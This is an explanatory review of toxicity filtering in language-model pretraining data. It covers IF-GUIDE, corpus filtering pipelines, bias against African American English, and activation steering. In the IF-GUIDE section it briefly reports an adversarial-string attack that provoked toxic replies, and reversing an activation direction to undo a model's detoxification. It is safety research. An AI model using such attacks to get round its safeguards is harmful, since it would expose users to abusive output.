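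loss = −Σ log *p*(other tokens) + λ · Σ log *p*(selected tokens)

The team set λ, the strength of the penalty, to 1.

Scoring is the slow step. A one-billion-parameter model takes 145 hours to score a billion tokens on one H100 graphics processor. Using a 160-million-parameter proxy model and faster arithmetic reduces this to 7.5 hours. In the team's tests, training a larger model on tokens picked by the proxy worked about as well as training it on tokens picked by a model its own size.

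Coalson and colleagues compared the method with two filters and two later corrections. DPO (direct preference optimisation) fine-tunes a finished model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. RAD (reward-augmented decoding) uses a second model to steer the first away from toxic words as it writes. These are the results for Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on an even mix of toxic and non-toxic openings:

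| Method | Openings with a toxic continuation | Perplexity (lower is better) | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Word blocklist | 45% | 18.5 | 49.8% |
| Toxicity classifier | 36% | 18.6 | 49.1% |
| DPO | 43% | 19.1 | 54.4% |
| RAD | 14% | not reported | 52.2% |
| IF-GUIDE | 6.5% | 22.2 | 46.4% |

The paper reports that IF-GUIDE produces up to 10 times less toxicity than an untreated model and up to 3 times less than alignment methods such as DPO and RAD. In this table, toxicity is about twice as high with RAD as with IF-GUIDE, and nearly seven times as high with DPO. IF-GUIDE also has the worst perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The two plain filters barely changed perplexity, unlike Welbl's strictest filter. They were milder (the classifier's threshold was 0.25), and the team replaced the deleted documents with clean ones, so the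 models had as much text to learn from as before.

The reductions may also look smaller when measured with a different classifier. Detoxify both picked the toxic examples that IF-GUIDE learned from and scored the results. On a classifier built to detect veiled hostility, IF-GUIDE lowered the rate in Pythia-1B's output from 56% to 23%, a factor of about 2.4, compared with about 9 on Detoxify. This was still the best result of any method the team tried, and some of the difference may be because veiled hostility is harder to remove.

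Two further experiments support the claim that later fixes are fragile. In the first, the team measured the average probability that each of the model's internal layers gave to toxic words at points where the untreated model was about to write something toxic. In the DPO version, this probability was similar to the untreated model's until the last three layers, and ended at 0.13 instead of 0.16. In the IF-GUIDE version, it did not exceed 0.004 in any layer. In the second experiment, the team attacked a smaller model, Pythia-410M, with strings of text optimised to provoke a particular toxic reply. The attack succeeded in roughly 40% of cases against the untreated and DPO versions, and in 22% against the IF-GUIDE version.

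IF-GUIDE includes toxic tokens in training and teaches the model to avoid them, so the argument that a model can't repeat what it never learned doesn't really apply. Coalson and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations that seems to produce this avoidance. When they reversed it, the model continued every opening with toxic text. The same manipulation never had that result in the untreated model. The treated model had evidently learned enough about toxic language to suppress it, and someone with access to the activations could use that knowledge to make the model produce it.

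The team also applied the same penalty to models that had already finished pretraining, including the 12-billion-parameter Pythia-12B. It cut the rate of toxic continuations by a factor of 3.9 to 10.8, about as much as in training from scratch, and raised perplexity by at most 6.5%. This looks like the better option for a developer who already has a model. The team didn't compare the two versions in the attack test, so training from scratch might still give more robust results.

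The models trained from scratch had at most about a billion parameters and learned from a billion tokens, repeated four times. That is tiny by current standards. The team expects the loss of fluency to shrink with more data, but hasn't tested this at the scale of a commercial model.

### What developers filter for now

Filtering is routine in 2025 and 2026, but much of it isn't aimed at hostility. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers documented nearly every step. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a web pipeline that began with 252.6 billion documents. A website blocklist removed about 1% of them. Rules about length, symbols and repetition removed far more, and one rule discards any document with fewer than five sentences, which would include the bicycle reply if it stood alone on a page.

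After removing duplicates, the developers sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics, scored them with a quality classifier and dropped the bottom 40% of each topic. They repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times. The classifier's examples of good writing included chatbot conversations and ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from a Reddit forum, so it should keep more helpful forum posts than a classifier modelled on Wikipedia. Sorting by topic also helps, because a page about bicycles doesn't have to outscore a page about physics. The pipeline as described has no toxicity classifier.

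Dolma, the corpus for the project's first models, used a classifier trained on labelled toxic comments, according to *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025). By OLMo 2, the emphasis had shifted to quality. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that OLMo 2's web text was the top 10% of an already filtered collection, as ranked by a quality classifier.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token collection that other developers build on, tries to reduce toxic content only by filtering web addresses. Its stricter offshoot, FineWeb-Edu, keeps pages that a classifier rates as educational. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a minimum rating of 3 leaves 1.3 trillion tokens, while a minimum of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion. Much of the web's casual writing presumably scores below 3, whether or not it is hostile.

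A quality classifier's ratings depend on the examples its developer chose. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a French and English model, tested how several of these classifiers rank questions from standard AI benchmarks. Keeping only the 5% of documents that OLMo 2's classifier ranks highest would make any leaked benchmark questions about 20 times more common in the training data. A filter that favours benchmark questions this strongly is unlikely to rate banter highly.

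Other open projects still screen for toxicity directly. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a multilingual model from Switzerland, includes toxicity filtering in data compliance, alongside consent and the removal of personal information. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the model's successor uses the same multilingual toxicity filters for text. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes combining a website blocklist with C4's older method of deleting documents that contain toxic words.

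Apertus's developers also honour requests from websites that don't want AI crawlers. If a site opts out this year, they remove its pages from earlier crawls too. A forum that blocks crawlers can therefore disappear from the corpus, including its older posts, even if its users are friendly.

The large laboratories disclose much less. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets, the latest from 2024. They found no description of filtering for harm in the reports on Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek-V3 or xAI's Grok-2. Google's report on Gemini mentions "safety filtering to remove harmful content based on our policies" without describing the filters, and its report on the open model Gemma is similarly general. For Llama 3, Meta marked toxic text without removing it and used the information later in development.

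Stranisci and Hardmeier take this as a sign that developers are losing interest in filtering and relying on post-training instead. That may be right, but a company that says nothing about its filters may still use them. The survey also can't show what the developers of today's leading models do.

### What filters throw away

The usual objection to filtering is that it removes useful text along with the hostile text. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, for example, the C4 word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. The toxicity classifiers also tended to remove women more often. Among Western women, the occupation removed most often was pornographic actor, so part of the gap reflects a deliberate choice to remove sexual content. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering made their model worse at predicting text about women than text about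 men, and harmed its performance on African American English (AAE) more than on white-aligned English.

A filter's mistakes matter more because people disagree about what it should catch. Profanity-check, which developers used for a large corpus called the Pile, marked only 35.8% of the sentences that the classifier for another corpus, Dolma, marked as harmful. Developers who choose a filter are therefore also choosing a definition of harm, often without saying so.

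Defenders of filtering reply that these are faults of current classifiers. Welbl and colleagues wrote that the trade-off may be avoidable, particularly if researchers can build less biased classifiers. Some filters now remove less text. Perspective, with a threshold of 0.8, removed only about 0.1% of the sentences in Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, far less than the C4 word list. But a filter can also remove less because it misses more, so a low removal rate isn't evidence of accuracy. Some developers rewrite the text instead of choosing between keeping and deleting it. Olmo 3's developers, for instance, turned posts from academic subreddits into quiz questions.

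IF-GUIDE is probably the best current support for the reply. It penalises 2% of tokens, whereas Welbl's strictest filter threw out 78% of documents, and it reduces measured toxicity by a larger percentage from its own baseline. At 7.5 hours per billion tokens, scoring the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining mix would take about 44,000 processor-hours, which a large developer could afford.

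IF-GUIDE's precision still depends on Detoxify, the classifier that determines which completions count as toxic. If Detoxify misclassifies a harmless way of speaking as abuse, IF-GUIDE will look for and penalise the tokens that teach the model to speak that way. The paper's fluency tests would probably miss this problem, because they used only text that Detoxify had scored below 0.25.

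## The case that filters remove dialect speakers' language

Critics of filtering say that annotators mislabel ordinary speech in some dialects, above all African American English (AAE), as abuse. They argue that toxicity classifiers trained on these labels learn the mistake, that filters then delete AAE from the corpus, and that the finished model works poorly for people who speak it. The evidence on annotators and classifiers is good, but it is much harder to establish how much of the harm to finished models comes from filters.

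### From annotators to classifiers

In African American English (AAE), "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

To find out where such scores come from, the team examined two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. One has about 25,000 tweets, labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The other has about 100,000, labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. The team estimated the probability that each tweet was in AAE with a dialect classifier that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, using census data on race and ethnicity.

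That probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one. Its correlations with the two hate labels were much weaker (−0.06 and 0.14). The workers therefore seem to have read AAE as rude more than as hateful, though a filter trained on their labels may discard text labelled either way. The way researchers gathered the tweets probably adds to the correlation. For the smaller collection, they searched for terms from a hate speech database, including some that are harmless when AAE speakers use them among themselves.

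Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets it had not seen. The first classifier marked 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English, the dialect classifier's category for language typical of areas with many white residents. The second wrongly marked 26.0% of AAE tweets and 4.5% of white-aligned tweets as abusive. These error rates were measured against the crowdworkers' labels, so the classifiers were harsher on AAE than the annotators had been.

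An ordinary accuracy score would not have shown the problem. The first classifier correctly labelled 94.3% of AAE tweets but only 87.5% of white-aligned ones, presumably because so many AAE tweets in the collection were labelled "offensive" that predicting that label was usually correct.

On a separate collection of 56 million tweets, the same classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, about twice the 18.5% it gave white-aligned tweets. Nobody had labelled these tweets, so the gap is evidence of bias only if tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average, an assumption the team states openly. The gap was smaller when the team used Twitter users' self-reported race from a survey instead of estimating dialect from words, with averages of 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users.

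The team also tested whether annotators would rate tweets differently if they knew more about the speaker. Crowdworkers rated 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each version of the task. Some saw only the tweet. Others also saw its estimated dialect or were asked to consider the author's likely race. The share of ratings that called an AAE tweet offensive to anyone fell from 42.5% to 33.1% with the dialect information and to 30.1% with the prompt about race. Ratings of whether a tweet offended the worker personally changed less, and only the prompt about race had a statistically significant effect, lowering the share from 26.9% to 18.0%.

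The lower ratings aren't necessarily correct. Three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. But the experiment shows that a label depends partly on what the annotator knows about the speaker, and a filter applied to billions of web pages usually has no information about who wrote them. Researchers have since tried to repair toxicity classifiers, but a filter built on the old labels still reproduces their errors.

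### What C4's blocklist removed

A word blocklist can cause the same problem without any annotators or classifier. The list Google used for C4 was originally meant to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without the blocklist and compared the result with the original. The list had removed 30 million of 395 million documents (8%), but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

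The team used the same dialect classifier as the tweet study and assigned each document to its most probable category:

| Variety of English | Documents the blocklist removed | Share of the finished corpus |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |

The filter was thus nearly seven times as likely to remove an AAE document as a white-aligned one. This is the most direct evidence that a filter in real use removes dialect text. Dodge and colleagues recommend that developers stop using blocklists on web text.

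Pornography accounts for only part of the loss. When the team grouped 100,000 deleted documents by topic, 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual, while other groups concerned science, medicine, law or politics. Documents that mention sexual orientation were especially likely to be deleted. In a small sample, 22% of documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The rest were, so the list often flagged documents correctly.

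Filters that remove text in a group's dialect can also remove text that mentions the group. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, studied 72,659 Common Crawl sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. In these sentences, the C4 list had flagged 76.8% of the mentions of transgender people and 48.5% of the mentions of cisgender people. A list of mostly racist and misogynist slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, because it lacks the relevant words. The developer's choice of list therefore affects which group loses more text.

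Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences for the same audit and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so this figure is not a general error rate. The students also disagreed with each other fairly often (a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

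The blocklist was also a late and fairly small step in making C4. Earlier cleaning rules had already cut 1.1 billion English documents to 395 million. They deleted lines without closing punctuation and pages with fewer than five sentences, which probably removed much casual writing in every dialect. Dodge and colleagues measured dialect only for the blocklist, so nobody can tell from their figures whether the earlier rules removed a larger share of AAE than of other English.

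### Whose writing a quality filter prefers

A quality filter judges text by its resemblance to examples of good writing, not by a list of forbidden words. To see whose writing resembles those examples, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. They trained a simple classifier to use the words and short phrases in a text to distinguish the examples of good writing (Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText) from ordinary Common Crawl pages. Its score is the probability that a text belongs with the good examples.

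"Whose Language Counts as High Quality?" (Gururangan et al., 2022) applied a re-creation of GPT-3's quality filter to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. The articles have similar purposes and authors of similar ages, and each school's address can be matched to public data about the area. On average, the filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better educated places.

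Each factor has a modest effect on the filter's scores for school newspapers when the others are held fixed. Doubling local home values raised a school's average score by about one percentage point, as did quadrupling the number of students. A school in an entirely rural county would score about seven points lower than one in an entirely urban county. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so a newspaper's score depends mostly on other things.

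Style and subject made a larger difference. In a sample of 10,000 opinion articles, doubling the length of a text raised its score by nine points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by five. Articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. Forum comments are typically short and full of "I" and "you", so a filter like this would tend to reject them whatever the writer's background.

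Gururangan and colleagues used the filter to score about 17,600 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers had rated as accurate or inaccurate, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. This result weakens a possible defence of the filter, that formal writing is more reliable. The filter also ranked Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays below fan fiction.

The school newspaper study provides little evidence about AAE specifically, because its main analysis doesn't measure dialect and teachers may have edited much of the writing. It supports the broader complaint that a filter modelled on Wikipedia and mainstream news favours people who already write that way.

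### How much African American English is left

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 open corpora for AAE, again with the dialect classifier trained on tweets. They counted a document if AAE was its most probable category, and used samples of the four largest corpora. They treated one corpus, FineWeb-Edu, as a baseline, because it keeps only educational text and should contain hardly any AAE. In the others, the share ranged from 0.007% to 0.18% of documents:

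| Corpus | Documents classed as AAE |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 without its blocklist | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The highest figure comes from RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection that other developers are meant to filter themselves. That figure is uncertain, with a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points. The proportion of AAE in FineWeb-Edu is about one-thirtieth of that in FineWeb, its parent collection.

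Deas and colleagues also examined how filters score AAE. They took the RedPajama-v2 documents to which the dialect classifier gave at least an 80% chance of being AAE, and an equal number with at least an 80% chance of being white-aligned. They ran 16 automatic filters over both sets, including filters for language, toxicity and quality. The filters use different scales, so the team converted each score *x* into

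*z* = (*x* − mean) / standard deviation

and reversed the sign where necessary, so that a higher *z* always meant a better chance of staying in the corpus. On average, 13 of the 16 filters favoured what the team calls White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans, over AAE.

Dolma's toxicity classifier was among the 13. Stranisci and Hardmeier describe Dolma's developers as one of the few teams to test their toxicity filter on different English dialects, so such testing evidently doesn't remove the problem.

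Two of the three exceptions are surprising because they use Wikipedia as their standard for good writing. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) says that filtering against Wikipedia mainly preserves Standard American English in a neutral, semi-formal style. If so, these two filters should have been among those that disfavoured AAE most.

The dialect classifier's mistakes may explain this. Three AAE speakers who had studied linguistics or language technology read 1,054 of the C4 texts it had picked out. They found recognisable features of AAE in 45% of the texts that the classifier rated 50% to 60% likely to be AAE, but in only 23% of those it rated more than 90% likely. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or the names of rap artists, which a filter modelled on an encyclopedia might well accept.

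This is a serious weakness in the 16-filter test, which used only documents that the classifier was at least 80% sure about. If RedPajama-v2 resembles C4, most of its "AAE" documents contained no AAE. The white-aligned documents were also about 50% longer on average, and quality filters can score longer documents higher. We also can't tell from average scores how many documents each filter would discard, because that depends on where a developer sets the threshold.

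The same doubt applies to the finding that C4's blocklist removed 42% of AAE documents, but here the human check supports the original claim. The three readers found genuine AAE more often among the documents the list removed than among those it left in. A separate automatic count of 17 grammatical features showed that the list made all of them rarer, especially the omission of a form of "be", as in "he running".

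### Scarce on the web or filtered out?

If AAE is rare on the web, changing the filters can have only a limited effect. C4's blocklist lowered AAE's share of documents from 0.11% to 0.07%, which is a large relative loss, but the dialect would have been scarce without the blocklist too. Even the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 has fewer than two AAE documents per thousand.

Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters. They gave the 16 filters AAE from transcripts of recorded conversations, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven filters scored the transcripts highest, which are the best example of how AAE speakers talk. Few such transcripts exist online, though, so even a filter that scores them highly can keep only a few.

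British spelling is a useful comparison because toxicity filters have no reason to remove spellings such as "colour". Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compared 1,813 pairs of American and British forms in six pretraining corpora. American forms were more common in all six, and in C4 they made up about 75% of the spellings and 67% of the vocabulary choices. They were also more common in each of 21 post-training datasets. A variety of English can therefore become the minority in training data just because less of the web uses it, even when it has high status and nobody considers it rude.

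AAE is in a much worse position than British English. A blocklist deletes two fifths of documents in AAE, but no blocklist deletes that share of documents in British English. Filters clearly make AAE scarcer, though removing them would still leave a corpus with very little AAE.

### What happens to the model

The best-known evidence that detoxification hurts AAE speakers comes from Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They applied four methods to a medium-sized version of GPT-2. One continued the model's training on harmless comments to try to make its output less toxic. Two steered the model away from toxic words during generation, and the last generated ten continuations and returned the one that a classifier rated least toxic. All four methods relied on the same collection of labelled comments.

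The team tested the models on harmless AAE tweets and on versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English with roughly the same meaning. Before any detoxification, GPT-2 already predicted the AAE versions much less well, with a perplexity about three times as high. The team also steered the model with GeDi, a method that combines its word probabilities with those of a smaller model. The ratio of AAE to white-aligned perplexity rose as the team strengthened the steering, reaching almost 400 at the strongest setting they plotted.

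The damage was also visible in what the models wrote. One tweet began with the writer confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman. GeDi continued the white-aligned version grammatically, with "so I said that she shouldn't wear", but continued the AAE version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". Crowdworkers compared such continuations with the original GPT-2's for 50 openings in each dialect. All four methods reduced toxicity, but the writing was consistently worse for AAE openings, and the models tended to change the subject.

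Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to the labelled comments. Annotators who don't know African American English misjudge it as toxic, and many toxic comments are about minorities, so the names of those groups also become associated with toxicity. A method trained on these labels avoids the dialect as well as the abuse, and stronger settings make this worse.

However, none of the four methods filters a corpus before pretraining, and the ratio of 400 comes from an extreme setting of one of them. Welbl and colleagues did filter the pretraining text, and they too found more harm to AAE than to white-aligned English. Together, the two studies make a good case that toxicity filters worsen an existing gap, at least in models from before 2022.

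### Gaps at every stage of a current model

More recent evidence shows that the gap persists but doesn't settle what causes it. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, August 2026) compares Standard American English with AAE at each stage of building and using a model. It uses pairs of texts with the same meaning, including the tweets from the GPT-2 experiment and reasoning problems written in both dialects.

The differences begin with tokenization, the step that cuts text into pieces. A tokenizer might keep "building" whole but cut "buildin'" into three. On average, AAE needed about 0.07 more tokens per word than standard English, while Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer. To test whether tokenization causes the gap in accuracy, Yang gave nine models the problems one character at a time. The gap grew in five models and shrank in four, so tokenization can't be the main cause.

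The next test concerns pretraining. Like IF-GUIDE, it uses the gradient of the loss on a document, *g*(*x*) = ∇*L*(*x*), which determines how training on that document moves the weights. If a model learned mainly from meaning, the AAE and standard versions of a problem should push the weights in nearly the same direction. Yang measures this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two gradients that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular:

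similarity = *g*(*x*) · *g*(*y*) / (|*g*(*x*)| |*g*(*y*)|)

A full gradient has one number for every weight, so the study first compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers in a way that roughly preserves the similarities between gradients. Across nine base models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, changing the dialect of a problem altered the gradient more than changing the problem did. Two versions of the same problem in different dialects had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English.

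For comparison, Yang also randomly deleted about 15% of the characters in the standard text. This gave a similarity of 0.36, almost the same as rewriting the problem in AAE. The models also predicted AAE less well. Their loss was 0.56 higher on average, so they gave each token about 57% as much probability.

The gradient result is less surprising given that pretraining rewards a model for predicting exact tokens, so spelling and grammar affect the gradient along with meaning. The "unrelated" problems also came from the same benchmark and probably shared a format and much of their phrasing, which would make their gradients more similar. Yang concludes that AAE is harder for models to learn from, but the similarity of two gradients doesn't directly measure that. A safer reading is that what a model learns from standard text carries over to AAE less well than the shared meaning would suggest.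 If so, the scarcity of AAE in training data would matter more, because training on the same facts in standard English couldn't make up for it.

Reward models, which score answers during post-training, showed no consistent prejudice. Yang gave ten of them the same problems and correct answers in standard English and AAE. Eight had a statistically significant preference on average, but the direction depended on the topic. They tended to score standard English higher in problems about algorithms and AAE higher in problems about planning. They also scored single words typical of AAE higher than those typical of standard English. Yang connects this to earlier evidence that post-trained models can be covertly but not openly prejudiced against AAE. Preferences that vary this much by topic are unlikely to correct a gap left by pretraining.

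The African American English (AAE) versions of the problems lowered the models' accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, while random character errors and translation into other languages lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.2 points. Larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also did worse on the AAE versions.

Yang trained no models and could examine the internals of only fairly small open ones, so the study can't show how much of the gap would disappear if developers had filtered differently. Measuring that would require training two otherwise identical models, one on a corpus that includes AAE and one on the same corpus with the AAE filtered out.

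### Why an unfiltered corpus isn't neutral

Defenders of filtering can also draw on *Data Caricatures*. The three AAE speakers who checked the C4 texts judged 28.9% of those with AAE features inappropriate for a model to generate and said 24.5% reinforced a stereotype. These texts had passed the blocklist, some because the writer had disguised a swear word with asterisks or an unusual spelling. The rates were higher in the version of C4 without the blocklist, so the list did remove some of what it was meant to remove.

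Much of the AAE in C4 may not come from AAE speakers. Deas and colleagues report that the readers judged 51% of the texts with AAE features unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-made. Others came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements ("Ball out by clicking the link below") or from forum users who exaggerated it. At least 12% of the documents the classifier picked out shared a run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. Lyrics are real AAE, but they differ from the way people write to a chatbot. A model trained on this material could learn a caricature of the dialect.

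The percentages for inappropriate and stereotypical texts are unreliable. The three readers agreed about stereotypes no more often than expected by chance (a kappa of −0.02), and about appropriateness only slightly more often (0.19). The team gave them no detailed definitions because it wanted their own views. Three other speakers might have objected to far more or far fewer texts.

The readers also judged what a model should write, which is a poor guide to what it should be trained on. A model may need to understand an angry or vulgar message from an AAE speaker even if it never writes one. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in White Mainstream English. Those users would still benefit from a chatbot trained on enough AAE to understand them.

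## The case for keeping the text and correcting the model later

A developer who doesn't want to lose African American English (AAE), or a useful thread with one vicious comment in it, can keep the forum text in the corpus and train the model to be polite after pretraining. Supporters of this approach think it also gives better control over the model. They argue that a model trained on a lot of abuse can distinguish it from slang or anger, and that later training can suppress what the model represents clearly without damaging much else. In their view, a model trained only on clean text represents abuse less clearly, so suppressing it either does little or harms unrelated abilities.

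Correction after pretraining also takes little compute, whereas a new filter has no effect until the developer pretrains a new model. When Coalson and colleagues applied their IF-GUIDE penalty to the finished model Pythia-2.8B, about 400 million tokens of extra training greatly reduced its toxicity. This training used 0.13% as much compute as pretraining the model.

### Toxicity filters and recognition

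The idea that exposure helps recognition got early support from Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two corpora, C4 (without its blocklist) and the Pile. Some versions left out documents that scored above a chosen threshold on Perspective. The team then fine-tuned every model in the same way to detect toxic text, so differences in detection should come from pretraining. These are the results for the Pile, relative to the model trained on all of it:

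| Documents removed | Share kept | Toxicity detection | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 99% | −0.5% | −1.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 97% | −0.9% | −9.2% |
| Above 0.7 | 91% | −1.0% | −18.1% |
| Above 0.5 | 81% | −1.6% | −26.7% |
| Above 0.3 | 60% | −2.7% | −31.1% |

Stricter filters reduced both toxic output and the ability to detect toxic text. The strictest one cut toxic output by almost a third but detection by less than 3%, a trade-off many developers would accept.

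The team also tried the opposite filter, which removed the least toxic 8% of C4. This gave the best detection scores, 1.4% above those of the model trained on the full corpus, but it also raised toxic output by 15.6%.

The loss of general ability is harder to interpret. On C4, toxicity filtering lowered scores on most kinds of question answering, even though the questions had nothing to do with toxicity. The average drop was 2.7% at the strictest threshold. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the filtered models may have done worse simply because they had less text to learn from. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) supports that explanation with a control experiment on very small models. Deleting the 3.4% of sentences that were toxic or hateful slightly harmed performance, but so did deleting the same number of harmless sentences. Only deleting the toxic sentences clearly reduced the models'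 bias, which is a point in favour of filtering.

The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, though. Removing the least toxic documents improved question answering by 1.7% on average, and a quality filter that discarded more than half of C4 improved it by 0.7%. Longpre and colleagues pretrained only one model per setting, so differences this small may be partly noise.

Their results also don't show that models learn to recognise abuse from forums. Leaving out the Pile's chat logs, emails, subtitles and Hacker News comments changed detection and toxic output by less than half a percent, but these sources made up only about 1% of the corpus. Leaving out books lowered detection by 1.3% and toxic output by 6.2%. Books were the most toxic part of the Pile, which fits the high toxicity that Gehman and colleagues measured in GPT-1.

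Longpre and colleagues recommended using pretraining to teach a model to recognise toxic text, and using later methods to reduce its toxic output. They didn't test whether those methods work any better on a model trained on more abusive text.

### How steering works

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, mainly using steering, which changes a model's output by shifting its internal activations as it generates text.

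A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates at each layer. The list can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Steering assumes that a concept such as toxicity corresponds to a direction in that space, so that moving the point one way makes the text more toxic and moving it the other way makes it less toxic. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak version of this assumption, that some concepts are approximately directions, from a strong version, that nearly all of them are. Steering away from toxicity needs only the weak version, as long as toxicity is one of those concepts.

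Li and colleagues used a method called inference-time intervention on Olmo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. The model has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each of the 384 heads, the researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell toxic from harmless texts using only that head's activations. They then select the 30 heads that separate the two best. While the model writes, the method moves the activations *h* of each selected head away from its toxicity direction *v*:

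*h*′ = *h* − α*v*

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and the team used values of 4, 8 and 12 for weak, medium and strong. Steering does not change the model's weights, so setting α to zero restores the original behaviour.

This shift can also affect other concepts. If another concept has the direction *u*, the shift changes the activations along *u* by −α(*v* · *u*). When the two directions are perpendicular, *v* · *u* is zero and the other concept is unaffected. When they have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the activations along *u* change by four fifths as much as those along *v*. If a model's directions for abuse and for frank medical language overlapped that much, steering it away from abuse would also make it worse at discussing the body.

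### Measuring entanglement

Some overlap is unavoidable, because a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. Li and colleagues measure it with a score they call entanglement, which is the largest absolute cosine similarity between one feature's direction and any other's:

*E*ᵢ = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|

All directions have length 1, so the score runs from 0 (perpendicular to every other feature) to 1. The score uses the absolute value because opposite directions interfere too. Pushing one feature down pushes the other up.

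For example, if the directions of three features lie at 0°, 60° and 120° in a plane, each feature has an entanglement of 0.5. If they lie at 0°, 10° and 95°, the first two features have an entanglement of 0.98 and the third has 0.09. A researcher could steer the third feature almost on its own, but the other two would be nearly impossible to separate.

The team first studied how entanglement depends on training data in a toy model whose internal space had only four dimensions. The training data came from three artificial sources, each of which produced sequences of four symbols according to its own rules. This gave 12 features to fit into four dimensions. For *N* features in *M* dimensions, the most entangled feature must score at least

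√((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*))

which is 0.43 here. The researchers made one source rarer than the others, varied how much data it supplied, and trained ten models on each mixture. When the source was very rare, its features were much more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the average for the other features, about 0.8.

By analogy, a model trained on a filtered corpus may represent toxicity along directions that it mostly uses for other things, and adding toxic text should give toxicity a more distinct representation. The toy sequences have no meaning, so the analogy needs support from real language. Some comes from *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo et al., 2025), which found that linear representations of factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, depend strongly on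 how often the relation's terms appear together in the pretraining data. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) adds that steering works best on concepts that are easy to read off with a linear method, and fails on concepts that the model doesn't yet represent at all.

### Adding 4chan to the training data

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Olmo-1B from scratch on C4, which they treated as almost entirely clean, mixed with posts from 4chan's /pol/ board. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the proportion of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, which increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models with different random seeds for each mixture.

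The added posts did little harm to general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, accuracy was 31.2% without 4chan, 32.8% when 4chan made up 20% of the training data, and 31.4% when it made up 25%. Guessing would give 25%, so these models were too weak for the test to be very informative. Their ability to label toxic statements improved steadily as the share of 4chan grew.

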